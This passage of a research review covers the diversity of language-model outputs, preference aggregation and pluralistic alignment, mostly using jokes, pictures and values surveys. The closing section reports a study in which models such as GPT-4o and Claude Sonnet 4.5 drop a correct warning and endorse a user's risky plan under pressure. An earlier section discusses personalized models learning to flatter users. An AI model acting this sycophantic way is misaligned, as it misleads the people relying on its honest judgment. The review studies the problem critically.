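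For jokes, the researchers used 100 topics and collected 30 jokes per topic with each method. They measured variety automatically, on a scale where 100% is the maximum, and also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Request | Automatic score, jokes | People's rating, jokes | People's rating, stories | People's rating, poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output at a time | 30.0% | 1.83 | 2.74 | 1.90 |
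| A plain list | 58.8% | 2.93 | 2.76 | 2.07 |
| A list with probabilities | 62.5% | 3.01 | 3.06 | 2.39 |

For jokes, about nine-tenths of the improvement came from just asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference to stories and poems. Smaller models lost some quality when producing several poems at once, and larger ones lost less. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rather than human readers, scored the quality.

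These gains also show that the model could still write the other jokes after training. It almost never did when someone asked for just one joke, which is how most people ask.

### How alike are the outputs?

Jiang and colleagues, who used the panels of 25 raters described earlier, also measured how similar models' answers are. They gave 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

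When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." This is less surprising for models from the same company, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also used some identical phrases to advertise iPhone cases.

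Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the requests were all in English, that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation, and that the experiment measured neither the quality of the answers nor the cause of the similarity. They report that randomly paired answers from the whole collection score only 0.1 to 0.2, but warn that this isn't a matched baseline. Two answers to the same request will resemble each other because they are about the same thing.

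In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a more demanding baseline by comparing the same models' answers to a single request when those answers expressed different ideas, such as the metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original experiment exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but a high similarity score doesn't prove that two answers share an idea.

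Schaeffer and colleagues also counted what the models compared time to. Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters of metaphors, with time as a river and time as a weaver. In 2,150 answers from the original experiment, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river. These figures contradict the description of two clusters, but they also show that most answers used the same metaphor. However, answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

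People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be matching human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this by collecting answers from people on a crowdsourcing site, but they suspected that most of the answers were written by AI and didn't use them.

A newer measurement does include people. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used 390 requests in 13 languages, which volunteers had answered for an earlier project. They had 23 open-weight models answer each request 50 times and used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues:

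| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, repeated | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison, since one person answering 50 times would probably also be repetitive. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages, with Basque as the exception. This is the best evidence so far that models' answers vary less than people's.

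Each request had only about three human answers, though, and some volunteers may have tried harder than others, which would make their answers differ in quality as well as in ideas. The models' answers were also about four times as long. Cutting every text to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's, but Davey and colleagues didn't repeat that check for pairs of different models.

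### Which stage of training narrows them?

Davey and colleagues found that the gap was larger in languages that a model translates into well. Better models might therefore be more repetitive. The study can't show why, because similarity scores alone don't distinguish averaging from typicality bias, or either of them from causes unrelated to raters.

Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at successive stages of training. Variety was 45.4% before any instruction training, 20.8% after the model had learned to imitate example answers, and 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the loss therefore came before the model saw any preference data, so neither typicality bias nor averaging in that data can explain that part of the loss. Some of the early loss may be an improvement, since a base model's poems are often off topic, and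 that counts as variety.

By contrast, Liu found that imitation training preserved variety and preference training reduced it, according to the review *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026). The review also describes a stock story pattern about someone called Elias and a lighthouse, which Hamilton and Mimno traced to 3,053 stories in the data used for one open model's later training. That model may have repeated the pattern mainly because its training examples contained it, regardless of what readers thought of it.

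A project can find out which training stage reduces variety by saving the model after each stage and counting the distinct jokes it produces in, say, 200 attempts. If variety falls during imitation training, the project needs more varied examples, because changing how it combines votes would affect only later stages.

### Pictures that people don't usually like

With images, a preference for the conventional can override a user's explicit request. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to include qualities people usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colors or a gloomy mood. Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. The researchers checked whether reward models gave the higher score to the picture that better fit the rewritten caption.

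HPSv3, a reward model trained on human preferences, did so only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. BLIP-L, an older model that matches images with text and has no preference training, did so 96.5% of the time, so the requests were not too hard to interpret. PickScore, also trained on preferences, scored 85%, so preference training doesn't always lower accuracy this much. Another AI model supplied the answer key, but its choices agreed well with people's.

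Guo and colleagues found the same tendency with emotions. They edited pictures of happy faces to make the people look angry, afraid or sad, then described the negative emotion in the prompt. HPSv3 scored the matching face higher than the happy original in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. It also scored Edvard Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23, while polished AI pictures often get 10 to 15.

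Guo and colleagues don't call this a technical failure. HPSv3 learned what people generally like, and most people probably prefer a sharp, cheerful picture to a blurry, gloomy one. The score becomes misleading when a developer uses it to train a generator for someone who asked for the blurry one. HPSv3's training data also left out much of the evidence of unusual tastes, because raters had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time and only pairs with more than 95% confidence among raters were included.

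In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) measured people's ratings as well as models'. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces that were all presented as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference, and everyone rated how attractive each face was. Among the real photographs, both groups tended to rank the more attractive face higher, though the effect was weaker in the group that ranked by image quality.

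The researchers then varied one facial feature at a time and recorded how reward models' scores changed. Of 40 features, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five models trained on human preferences. The exception was ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put less emphasis on personal taste.

Optimizing for such a score can override the user's request. PixArt-α, an image generator, initially followed the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", and its pictures averaged 0.15 on an automatic attractiveness scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of adjustment to raise the score from HPSv2.1, an earlier version of HPSv3, their average attractiveness was 0.87. In separate experiments, training generators on reward models' scores also made generated faces younger and more often female.

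Mannering and colleagues reduced the bias by adjusting each score for the face's attractiveness. For one combination of generator and reward model, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09. A developer could try the same with text by lowering scores for familiarity, but would have to decide how much of people's liking for familiar text is bias and how much is taste.

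### Perhaps people like typical work

People may simply enjoy typical work. A familiar kind of joke is easy to follow, and enjoying it isn't an error. On this view, *a* in the formula measures part of a joke's quality, and Zhang and colleagues were wrong to treat it as a bias.

The face study gives some support to both sides. Participants who ranked real photographs by image quality still favored attractive people, although the photographs were presumably of similar quality, so attractiveness seems to have distorted their judgments. But participants who gave their aesthetic preference could not be wrong to prefer an attractive face. Most preference data for jokes and stories is of this second kind.

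Even if people genuinely like typical jokes, training still makes the common jokes more common. The judge would score each joke accurately on its own, but its scores leave out how people feel about hearing the joke again. Suppose someone asks for five jokes. A typical joke rates 7 the first time and 1 on each repeat, so five tellings total 11. Five different, slightly less typical jokes rated 6 each would total 30. A judge that scores jokes separately would still choose the typical joke all five times.

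The defense is also weak when the user has asked for something unusual. Guo and colleagues accept that an image generator may aim for general appeal by default, as long as it follows explicit requests for something else. They cite Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image as generators that produce both conventional and deliberately ugly pictures well, so a developer doesn't have to choose between them.

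For users who don't specify, a developer could have people compare whole sets of outputs, such as ten jokes from a narrow policy and ten from a more varied one whose jokes score slightly lower individually. If people preferred the narrow set even after reading all ten jokes, the developer would have good reason to keep the narrow policy. Raters should also say which joke in each set they liked best and how much they liked it. In the example with three groups, a set that included all four jokes would give everyone a joke they rate 9, while ten copies of the mild joke would never score above 6.5.

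## Training for many tastes instead of one average

A chatbot that talks to people one at a time can tell a dark joke to someone who loves dark humor and a pun to someone else, instead of telling everyone the mild joke from the previous section. This is one form of pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve people with different preferences or values without reducing them to one average.

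Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three aims. Suppose someone asks for a joke about cats, and 50% of the target audience likes puns best, 30% dry jokes and 20% dark ones. Each aim calls for a different response:

| Aim | Response | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | A pun, a dry joke and a dark joke together | Does the list cover the kinds of joke that the audience accepts? |
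| Steerable pluralism | A dark joke, if the user has asked for dark humor | Does the joke fit the stated taste? |
| Distributional pluralism | Over many requests, 50% puns, 30% dry jokes and 20% dark ones | Do the shares match the audience's? |

The first name comes from the Overton window, the range of political views that the public finds acceptable. Variety alone doesn't satisfy any of the three tests. Ten very different jokes fail the first test if none is of a kind the audience likes. Variety isn't always necessary either, since a system that tells almost nothing but puns passes the last test if the audience likes almost nothing else.

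A comedy-writing tool should offer a range of jokes, because the writer will pick one and can easily ignore the others. A general assistant should usually adapt to the user's taste, and offer a range while it has no information about it.

Training a model to match the spread of people's reactions makes sense when its task is to predict how a crowd would react. *SimBench*, a test of such simulations, includes 136 jokes from Jester, with an average of 779 human ratings each. It divides Jester's scale into five bands, and a good simulation should reproduce the share of people in each band, including those who hated the joke. Nothing is known about the raters' backgrounds, so the ratings can't be used to check whether a simulation is right about any particular group.

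Matching the audience's mix of tastes works badly for a single user. If a chatbot picks the kind of joke at random in proportion to the audience's preferences, a random user gets their favorite kind 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If it always told puns, that would rise to 50%. Random choice does at least give variety to someone who keeps asking for jokes.

### Giving raters something to disagree about

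To serve different tastes, developers need ratings that reveal them. When a rater chooses the best of four puns, the choice can't show whether they prefer dark humor. If a model writes a dark joke 5% of the time, four independent attempts will include at least one dark joke just 19% of the time, so about four comparisons in five reveal nothing about who likes them.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied this problem with values instead of jokes. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples designed to be nationally representative. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, including one for a funny wedding toast to a groom the speaker used to date. Each participant saw 20 requests, each with four possible answers. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3,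 an open model. The researchers picked the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in the middle. Most of the scales ran from traditional to secular values, or from security (which the researchers call survival values) to self-expression.

People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned toward secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of the participants' scores fell within the models' range.

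The models' answers wouldn't necessarily disappoint the other 59%, because the scores leave out every case where a participant chose Llama's default answer. Participants did so 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, so many were evidently happy with an ordinary answer. The models, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old now.

The results on candidate answers matter more to anyone collecting ratings. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, on average. Zhang and colleagues then asked the model for all four at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The figure rose to 60%, although the instruction didn't mention tradition. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less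 likely. It works much like the request for five coffee jokes in the previous section.

To see whether training could use the extra variety, they had GPT-4o play raters who always prefer one value. They then trained Llama models on its choices and measured how often the trained model's answer expressed more of that value than the original model's. These are the results for a small Llama model after direct preference optimization, a method that trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model:

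| Preferred value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, deliberately different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

A result of 50% means that training changed nothing. Zhang and colleagues tried 32 combinations of value, training method and model size. In 31, deliberately different answers from one model beat independent answers from 21 models. However, GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, and it was a far more consistent rater than any person. The experiment shows that training can miss a preference when the candidate answers are similar, but real people's preferences may be harder to learn even from varied answers.

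The researchers used this sampling method to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues also selected a subset from each country that is roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity:

| Country | All annotators | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,192 | 775 |
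| Brazil | 703 | 575 |
| United States | 672 | 350 |
| Italy | 531 | 290 |
| France | 505 | 225 |

Each conversation began with one default answer and three deliberately different ones, and in later turns all four were deliberately different. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can study both individual annotators and disagreements over a single prompt. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

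Even the balanced subsets don't fully represent the five countries. All annotators needed some English, people over 55 often needed help over video call to use the software, and the researchers could not balance education levels. Llama 3.3 also wrote all the candidate answers, so they are only as varied as that model could make them.

A project on humor would need a different instruction, because four jokes that "represent diverse values" could all be puns with different morals. The instruction should ask for different kinds of humor, and the researchers should check that each kind appeals to someone. Otherwise, raters may be rejecting a kind of humor only because the model writes it badly.

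### Separate models for groups

The most direct way to train for several tastes is to divide the raters into groups and train a reward model on each group's votes. The developer then trains one policy per reward model, or has one policy write several jokes and picks the one that the reward model for the user's group scores highest. This requires a group label for every vote and enough votes from each group. Dividing 20,000 votes by five countries, two sexes and four age bands leaves only 500 votes on average for each of the 40 groups.

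Tikhonov and Ivanov point out in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* that humor preferences vary with audience, context and culture. *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), a survey of research on computer-generated humor, recommends prioritizing "demographic-aware" jokes.

The evidence for using demographics to predict taste is weak. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, preferences varied a lot within each country but looked similar across countries. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) inferred people's tastes from their ratings and tested whether those tastes revealed personal characteristics. A profile based on ratings of artworks could predict how much someone liked abstract art, but not the person's age, sex or interest in art. Age and sex therefore can't predict much about taste either. However, a person's country does help predict whether they will understand a joke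 that depends on a local reference.

Developers can instead group people by their votes, as Marco and colleagues did when they found two clusters of readers. This avoids stereotypes based on age or nationality, but clustering software will divide people even when there is no natural gap between them. Higashi found no such gap in people's taste for abstract or figurative art. Most raters were near the middle, with fewer and fewer toward either end, so any dividing line would separate people who hardly differ.

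Accurate overall predictions can also hide errors about groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group prefers option A, compared with 20% of another group of the same size. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts the correct overall split of 50–50. Developers therefore need to test predictions for each group separately, with enough raters in each.

### A profile from a few choices

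A developer can infer a profile for each user instead of grouping users. In Higashi's method, a model learns from many people's ratings to describe each joke with eight numbers. It also learns to turn one person's ratings into four numbers, which determine how much each quality of a joke matters to that person. This is similar to refitting a judge's attribute weights for a new audience of one person. Training requires many people who each rated a fair number of items, and a record of who gave each rating.

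Higashi tested the profiles on people whose ratings had played no part in training. The model saw some of each person's ratings and predicted the others. The last two columns show how well the predictions correlated with the actual ratings:

| Items | Ratings seen per person | Average of other people's ratings | Personal profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes (Jester) | 20 | 0.341 | 0.381 |
| Jokes (Jester) | 50 | 0.341 | 0.400 |
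| Artworks | 20 | 0.435 | 0.523 |
| Artworks | 100 | 0.435 | 0.554 |
| Photographs | 100 | 0.476 | 0.497 |

The profiles helped most with art and only a little with jokes. Higashi also tested them on pairs of items that the crowd liked equally, where an average can't predict which one a person will prefer. The profiles predicted the preferred item 62% of the time for artworks and 54% for jokes. Part of the remaining error is noise, so the profiles may have captured more of people's private taste than these figures suggest.

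The size of the gain depends on the raters as well as the items. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, a personal profile improved predictions by 0.028, compared with 0.123 for the original raters. Higashi could not determine whether the cause was culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale. A developer should therefore measure the gain on the product's own users before adding personalization.

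About 28% of the original art raters had the opposite preference from the crowd on the main dimension of taste, which ran from abstract to figurative art. Letting the model reverse a preference, instead of only strengthening or weakening it, raised the correlation for artworks from 0.554 to 0.575. The same change raised the correlation for jokes by at most 0.007. People may differ mainly in how much they care about each quality of a joke, though Higashi warns that this comparison can miss some reversals.

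*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) tested personalization on AI-generated pictures. About 200 people rated 5,077 pictures, and each picture received 15 ratings. The paper's model learned a profile for each person in the training data. For a new user, it compares 15 pictures the user has rated with those people's favorites, finds the five most similar people and blends their profiles.

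When predicting which of two pictures a new user had rated higher, the model was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, the best pooled reward model. Some of this two-point gain may not come from personalization, because Maerten and colleagues trained their model on the same kind of pictures but did not retrain HPSv3. A fairer comparison would use their own model without the user profiles.

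Pairs on which two users disagreed are more informative, because a model that gives everyone the same answer can't score above 50%. On these pairs, the personalized model scored 61.4% for people it already had profiles for and 55.2% for new ones. Fifteen ratings are evidently too few to learn most of what distinguishes a person's taste. A system should therefore start from the crowd's average and rely more on the profile as ratings accumulate. It should also first ask new users to rate jokes that divide people, since a joke that everyone likes doesn't help identify a new user's taste.

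Better predictions also led to pictures that people liked slightly more. Maerten and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt to raise the score that their model predicted for a particular person. Six people with existing profiles then compared the resulting pictures. On a chess-style rating scale, pictures made for the viewer's own taste scored 1065, those made for someone else's taste 1038, and those from the original prompt 1016. At these ratings, viewers should prefer their own version to the original about 57% of the time, and to a version made for someone else about 54% of the time. Almost half of the improvement over the original would also have come from optimizing for another person's taste. Pictures optimized for HPSv3 scored 959, lower than those from the original prompt.

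The researchers also gave their model information such as age and gender, and used the model to generate pictures for whole age groups. The pictures for younger people had more saturated colors. The researchers didn't show the pictures to people of different ages, so this might reflect a real difference in taste or just as easily a stereotype.

A profile can be a set of criteria instead of a list of numbers. The system in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) infers which criteria matter to a user from a few pairs of chosen and rejected pictures, then judges new pictures by those criteria. It needs no extra training for each user. If the criteria are in plain words, the user could also read them and correct mistakes. For fiction, *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) provides a preference dataset designed for personalization.

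### A few reward models that reproduce the split

Many datasets record how many raters chose each output but not who they were, which rules out both groups and profiles. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, need only the totals. They train a small set of reward models that disagree with each other in the same proportions as people do. The share of people that the set predicts will prefer joke A to joke B is

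$$\hat{p}(A \text{ over } B) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]$$

Here *k* is the number of reward models, $r_j$ is the score from model *j*, and $\alpha_j$ is that model's weight. The weights add up to 1. The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if model *j* scores A higher and 0 if it scores B higher. The set is perfectly calibrated if the predicted share $\hat{p}$ equals the true share *p* for every pair, and its error is the average of $(\hat{p}-p)^2$.

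Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. A single reward model that scores A higher predicts that 100% of people prefer A, so its squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it scores B higher, the error is 0.36. Two reward models can reduce the error to zero if the one that scores A higher has a weight of 0.6 and the one that scores B higher has a weight of 0.4.

If 70% of people prefer joke C to joke D in a second pair, the same two models can't match that share, because they can only produce 0%, 40%, 60% or 100%. Three models with weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 can match both pairs if the first model alone prefers A and the first two prefer C. Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of models needed depends on how much error the developer will accept, not on how many people there are.

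The researchers train the models one at a time. The first learns from the raters' actual shares instead of the majority's choice. If it prefers A in the 60–40 pair, the set's predicted share for A is 0.4 too high, and the next model trains on that error, which pushes it toward B. After adding each model, the researchers recalculate all the weights. Every pair needs several raters, because a pair with only one vote always looks unanimous.

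The researchers tested the method on four datasets of chatbot answers and summaries, none of them about humor. The datasets averaged between 3.5 and 10 judgments per pair, although in one dataset the judgments came from models. Sets of two to four reward models had lower error than any single model that always picks one side could achieve, and adding models beyond about six helped little.

An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 0.41 also predicts a 60–40 split exactly, so matching the split is a low bar. A set of reward models becomes useful in training, because strong training on that single gap produces a policy that nearly always tells joke A, as an earlier section showed. With two reward models, the developer can train one policy that favors A and another that favors B, and use them for any of the three aims. The system can show a joke from each policy, let the user choose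 a policy, or pick one at random according to its weight.

The reward models don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. If 60% of people prefer joke A to joke B and 60% prefer joke C to joke D, the share who prefer both A and C could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A reward model that scores A above B and C above D might therefore represent most of the audience or a small part of it. This makes the method better for producing varied jokes than for learning what any one person finds funny.

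### Flattery and narrow tastes

A system that learns from one person's ratings can learn to flatter that person. Suppose a user asks an assistant to judge her limericks and rates warm replies higher than honest ones. A profile trained on those ratings will favor praise, with no other raters' scores to balance hers. Developers can reduce the risk by training the profile only on her ratings of other people's jokes and never using it to assess her own work. To test for flattery, they can label the same limerick as hers in one trial and as a stranger's in another, then check that the verdict is the same. The experiments with jokes and pictures couldn't reveal this problem because nobody in them rated a response to their own work.

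Personalization can also narrow what people encounter. Suppose a user gives one dry joke a 3 because he is in a bad mood. If the system then tells him only dark jokes, he will have no chance to show that he likes dry ones too. It could instead reserve one joke in ten for other kinds. If he would rate his predicted favorites 7 and the others 5, his average rating would fall only from 7 to 6.8, and his ratings of the others could reveal mistaken predictions and changes in his taste. The picture experiment also suggests that viewers lose little from variety, since pictures made for someone else's taste should still win about 46% of comparisons with those made for the viewer's own.

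Halpern and colleagues keep their set of reward models small, partly to avoid echo chambers, in which people encounter only what they already agree with. A small set limits how closely a system can fit any one person, but it also leaves out people with rare tastes and doesn't stop a user from choosing the same policy every time.

In *Side-Splitter*, Veale instead looks for jokes that divide people. His system writes a comedy routine about a topic such as Tesla or guns and presents it as a comic strip. A language model rates, from 0 to 100, how offensive each joke would be to a supporter of the topic and then to a critic. The system is meant to keep only jokes rated at least 25 points more offensive to the supporter. One joke calls the podcaster Tucker Carlson a national treasure, then adds, "There is a reason why some treasures are buried."

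Training on average ratings would tend to remove such jokes. Veale's system tells ten jokes by default so that different people can find different ones to laugh at. He also wants it to be equally hard on both sides, but fewer than 5% of the 5,000 jokes it has accepted were rated more offensive to critics than to supporters. He suggests restoring the balance by switching topics, for example from Elon Musk to Sam Altman.

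A joke can infuriate one side and bore the other, so the gap in how offensive the two sides find it doesn't measure how funny it is. Veale uses offensiveness because he considers language models poor judges of what is funny. He reports no test with an audience, so it remains unknown whether a topic's critics laugh at the jokes that the model predicts will offend the topic's supporters.

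## What the lessons from taste show about contested values

Jokes are also a cheap trial for harder subjects, such as assisted dying or free speech. The argument for using them this way has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Informed people disagree about values, as they do about taste.
2. Developers combine both kinds of opinion with the same methods.
3. So a method that erases disagreement about jokes will probably erase disagreement about values too.

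There is good evidence that people disagree about values. In the YouGov survey described in the previous section, people within each of the five countries varied widely in how they chose between answers that expressed different values. Wu and Bodhwani add that differences can persist even among people from similar backgrounds. The survey didn't measure how well informed anyone was, so some of this variation may come from ignorance. But philosophers who have spent years studying assisted dying still disagree about it.

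The second premise is true of the basic method. A reward model's loss is calculated the same way whether a vote concerns a pun or euthanasia. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that supports legal assisted dying, strong training can make the model give that answer almost every time, as with the 60–40 jokes. Training on written principles doesn't avoid the problem. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone still has to combine people's views about which principles to include, and use discretion when principles conflict.

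However, developers also write special rules for contested topics. A chatbot might tell everyone the same joke and still describe both sides of the abortion debate. A failure on jokes therefore shows what the shared method does without such rules, and the finished product may behave differently on contested topics.

### Why failure is better evidence than success

Disagreement should be easier to preserve about jokes than about values, because most people readily accept that others laugh at different things, and a chatbot can give each user a different joke. A method that can't preserve disagreement about jokes is therefore unlikely to do so for values, though one that succeeds with jokes may still fail with values.

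Suppose half of all methods preserve disagreement about values, and 90% of those pass a test on jokes, as do 60% of the rest. Passing then raises the chance that a method works for values from 50% to 60%, while failing lowers it to 20%. The numbers are invented, but a failure will change the estimate more than a pass whenever most methods pass the easier test.

Whether a failure in judging taste would also occur with contested values depends partly on its cause. The model judges that gave high scores to irrelevant Oogiri answers misjudged something about jokes, which tells us little about how they would handle assisted dying. A policy that turns a 60–40 vote into near-unanimity is more worrying, because the calculation that produces this result is the same for any subject.

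### Where values differ from taste

Some questions need a single answer for everyone. Wu and Bodhwani use the example of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. In their hypothetical figures, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. Suppose the three groups rate the plans out of 10 as follows:

| Plan | Broad expansion group | Exemptions group | Current access group | Mean |
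|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 9 | 5 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Expand with exemptions | 7 | 9 | 6 | 7.4 |
| Keep current access | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3.2 |

The exemptions plan wins, much as the mild joke did in an earlier example. But residents have to share the same streets, while listeners can each hear a different joke, so a compromise that nobody hates may be the best choice for a city. Bradley-Terry training tends to favor broadly acceptable outputs, which is therefore a fault when a model tells jokes but may be a strength when it chooses a city plan. It is also a fault in a chatbot that residents consult before the vote, because the chatbot isn't making the decision and can explain all three plans.

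Value judgments also often concern what may happen to other people. Someone who enjoys dark jokes can hear them in private with little harm to anyone else. Someone who thinks employers should be free to reject disabled applicants is judging how to treat people who may not be on the rating panel. If 5% of the panel is disabled, the other 95% can outvote them on every question about disability. A developer who relies on the average gives no extra weight to the people who would be harmed.

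Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, object instead that some moral disagreement is plain error. Kölbel's idea of faultless disagreement may suit Olivia and Felicity's dispute about Matisse, but few people would apply it to a dispute about slavery. A chatbot built in 1800 to represent every common opinion would have presented support for slavery as a respectable view.

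Realism is disputed, including among people who work on AI. Sibarium's (2026) Washington Free Beacon article about the ethicists shaping Anthropic's Claude models is headlined *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'*. But even a convinced realist has a reason to keep minority opinions visible. Early opponents of slavery were outnumbered in many places, and a system that followed the majority would have hidden the view that was right. Realists would want the system to report how many people hold each view and also to weigh the arguments for it, which preference votes alone don't supply.

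Finally, whoever makes a public decision must justify it to the people who lose. A shopkeeper whose street closes to cars can reasonably demand an explanation, while nobody owes one to a listener who dislikes puns. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens should justify the basic use of political power with reasons that others could reasonably accept. A reward score of 7.4 is not such a reason, and even a system that predicted every resident's vote perfectly would not provide the justification the city needs.

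### A joke at a group's expense

Taste and values meet in a joke that mocks a group. A listener can laugh at such a joke and think it was wrong to tell it, or find it harmless and dull. Suppose 100 people answer both questions:

| | All right to tell | Wrong to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Funny | 45 | 15 |
| Not funny | 20 | 20 |

Now suppose the developer asks only "Is this a good joke?" The 15 people who laughed but disapproved could answer either way, so if those who didn't laugh say no, between 45 and 60 people will say yes. No total in that range shows that 35 people thought it was wrong to tell the joke. The 2021 joke project avoided this problem by collecting separate ratings for funniness and offense. Separate ratings still don't settle how much the objections should count. If ten of the 100 people belong to the mocked group and all ten object, they make up less than a third of the objectors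 and a tenth of the panel.

The three aims of pluralistic alignment give different advice about this joke:

- **Overton pluralism** favors a list that covers the kinds of joke the audience accepts. Since 65 people think it is all right to tell the joke, it might belong on the list. But a chatbot can describe the case for closing a street without closing it, whereas including a joke in a list means telling it. A better use of this aim would be to explain why some people find the joke funny and others find it demeaning.
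- **Steerable pluralism** favors telling the joke to a user who asks for that kind of humor. This is reasonable if the user is the only audience. It works badly if the user plans to send the joke to a member of the group, whose preferences the system never asked about.
- **Distributional pluralism** favors telling such jokes about as often as the audience would choose them. In a town where most people enjoy mocking a minority, the system would reproduce the mockery in proportion.

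None of the three aims includes a test for whether the joke wrongs anyone. A developer has to add that limit separately, as OpenAI (2025) did in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. A root-level rule, which developers and users can't override, banned insults and demeaning language aimed at protected groups. In one example, a user wants new ways to taunt a schoolmate for being gay, and the model declines but offers to help get laughs without putting anyone down. A weaker rule against gratuitous abuse allowed exceptions on request. In the example for that rule, a short, balding computer science professor asks to be roasted, and the model is supposed to comply by making fun of his hairline.

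In these examples, how funny the joke is doesn't decide the matter. The professor chose to be the target, and the schoolmate didn't. But the examples also differ because sexual orientation, unlike baldness, is a protected characteristic. A gay comedian who wants jokes about his own dating life would be a harder case, because he consents to being mocked but the jokes may demean other gay people.

### When the model gives way

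A system can represent many views across its users and still agree with whoever is talking to it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that this makes aggregation an incomplete approach to pluralism. Suppose a chatbot tells both supporters and opponents of car-free streets that they are right. Its answers across the city may match public opinion, yet no resident hears a serious objection to their own view.

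Vishwarupe and colleagues blame sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when another answer would be more accurate or balanced. Raters sometimes prefer well-written agreement to a correct objection, and training on their choices can strengthen this tendency. The researchers want a model instead to acknowledge the limits of a perspective (scoping), point out conflicts with other reasonable views or the evidence (signalling), and change its position only for good reasons (repair).

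To see how often models do this, they wrote 198 two-turn conversations about subjects such as health, money and work. In one example from the paper, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency. The model warns against it, the user insists without offering any new argument, and the model then endorses the plan. Three annotators from outside the research team coded the real conversations:

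| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 198 | 100 |
| Model moved toward the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Share of revisions coded as giving in to pressure | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Share of revisions coded as principled | 18.4% | 11.2% |

The first percentage in each column is the most useful, but it overstates the problem because a third of the users' claims were broadly correct, and moving toward those could be an improvement. Even if Claude was right to move in all 66 of those conversations, it also moved in about 79 of the other 132, or 60%.

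The low rate of principled revisions is less informative because, by design, the user never gave new evidence or a new argument. The model could make a principled revision only by finding a reason of its own. Annotators also coded a revision as giving in whenever its basis was unclear. This rule would tend to make the rate of giving in too high, although Vishwarupe and colleagues describe that rate as a lower bound.

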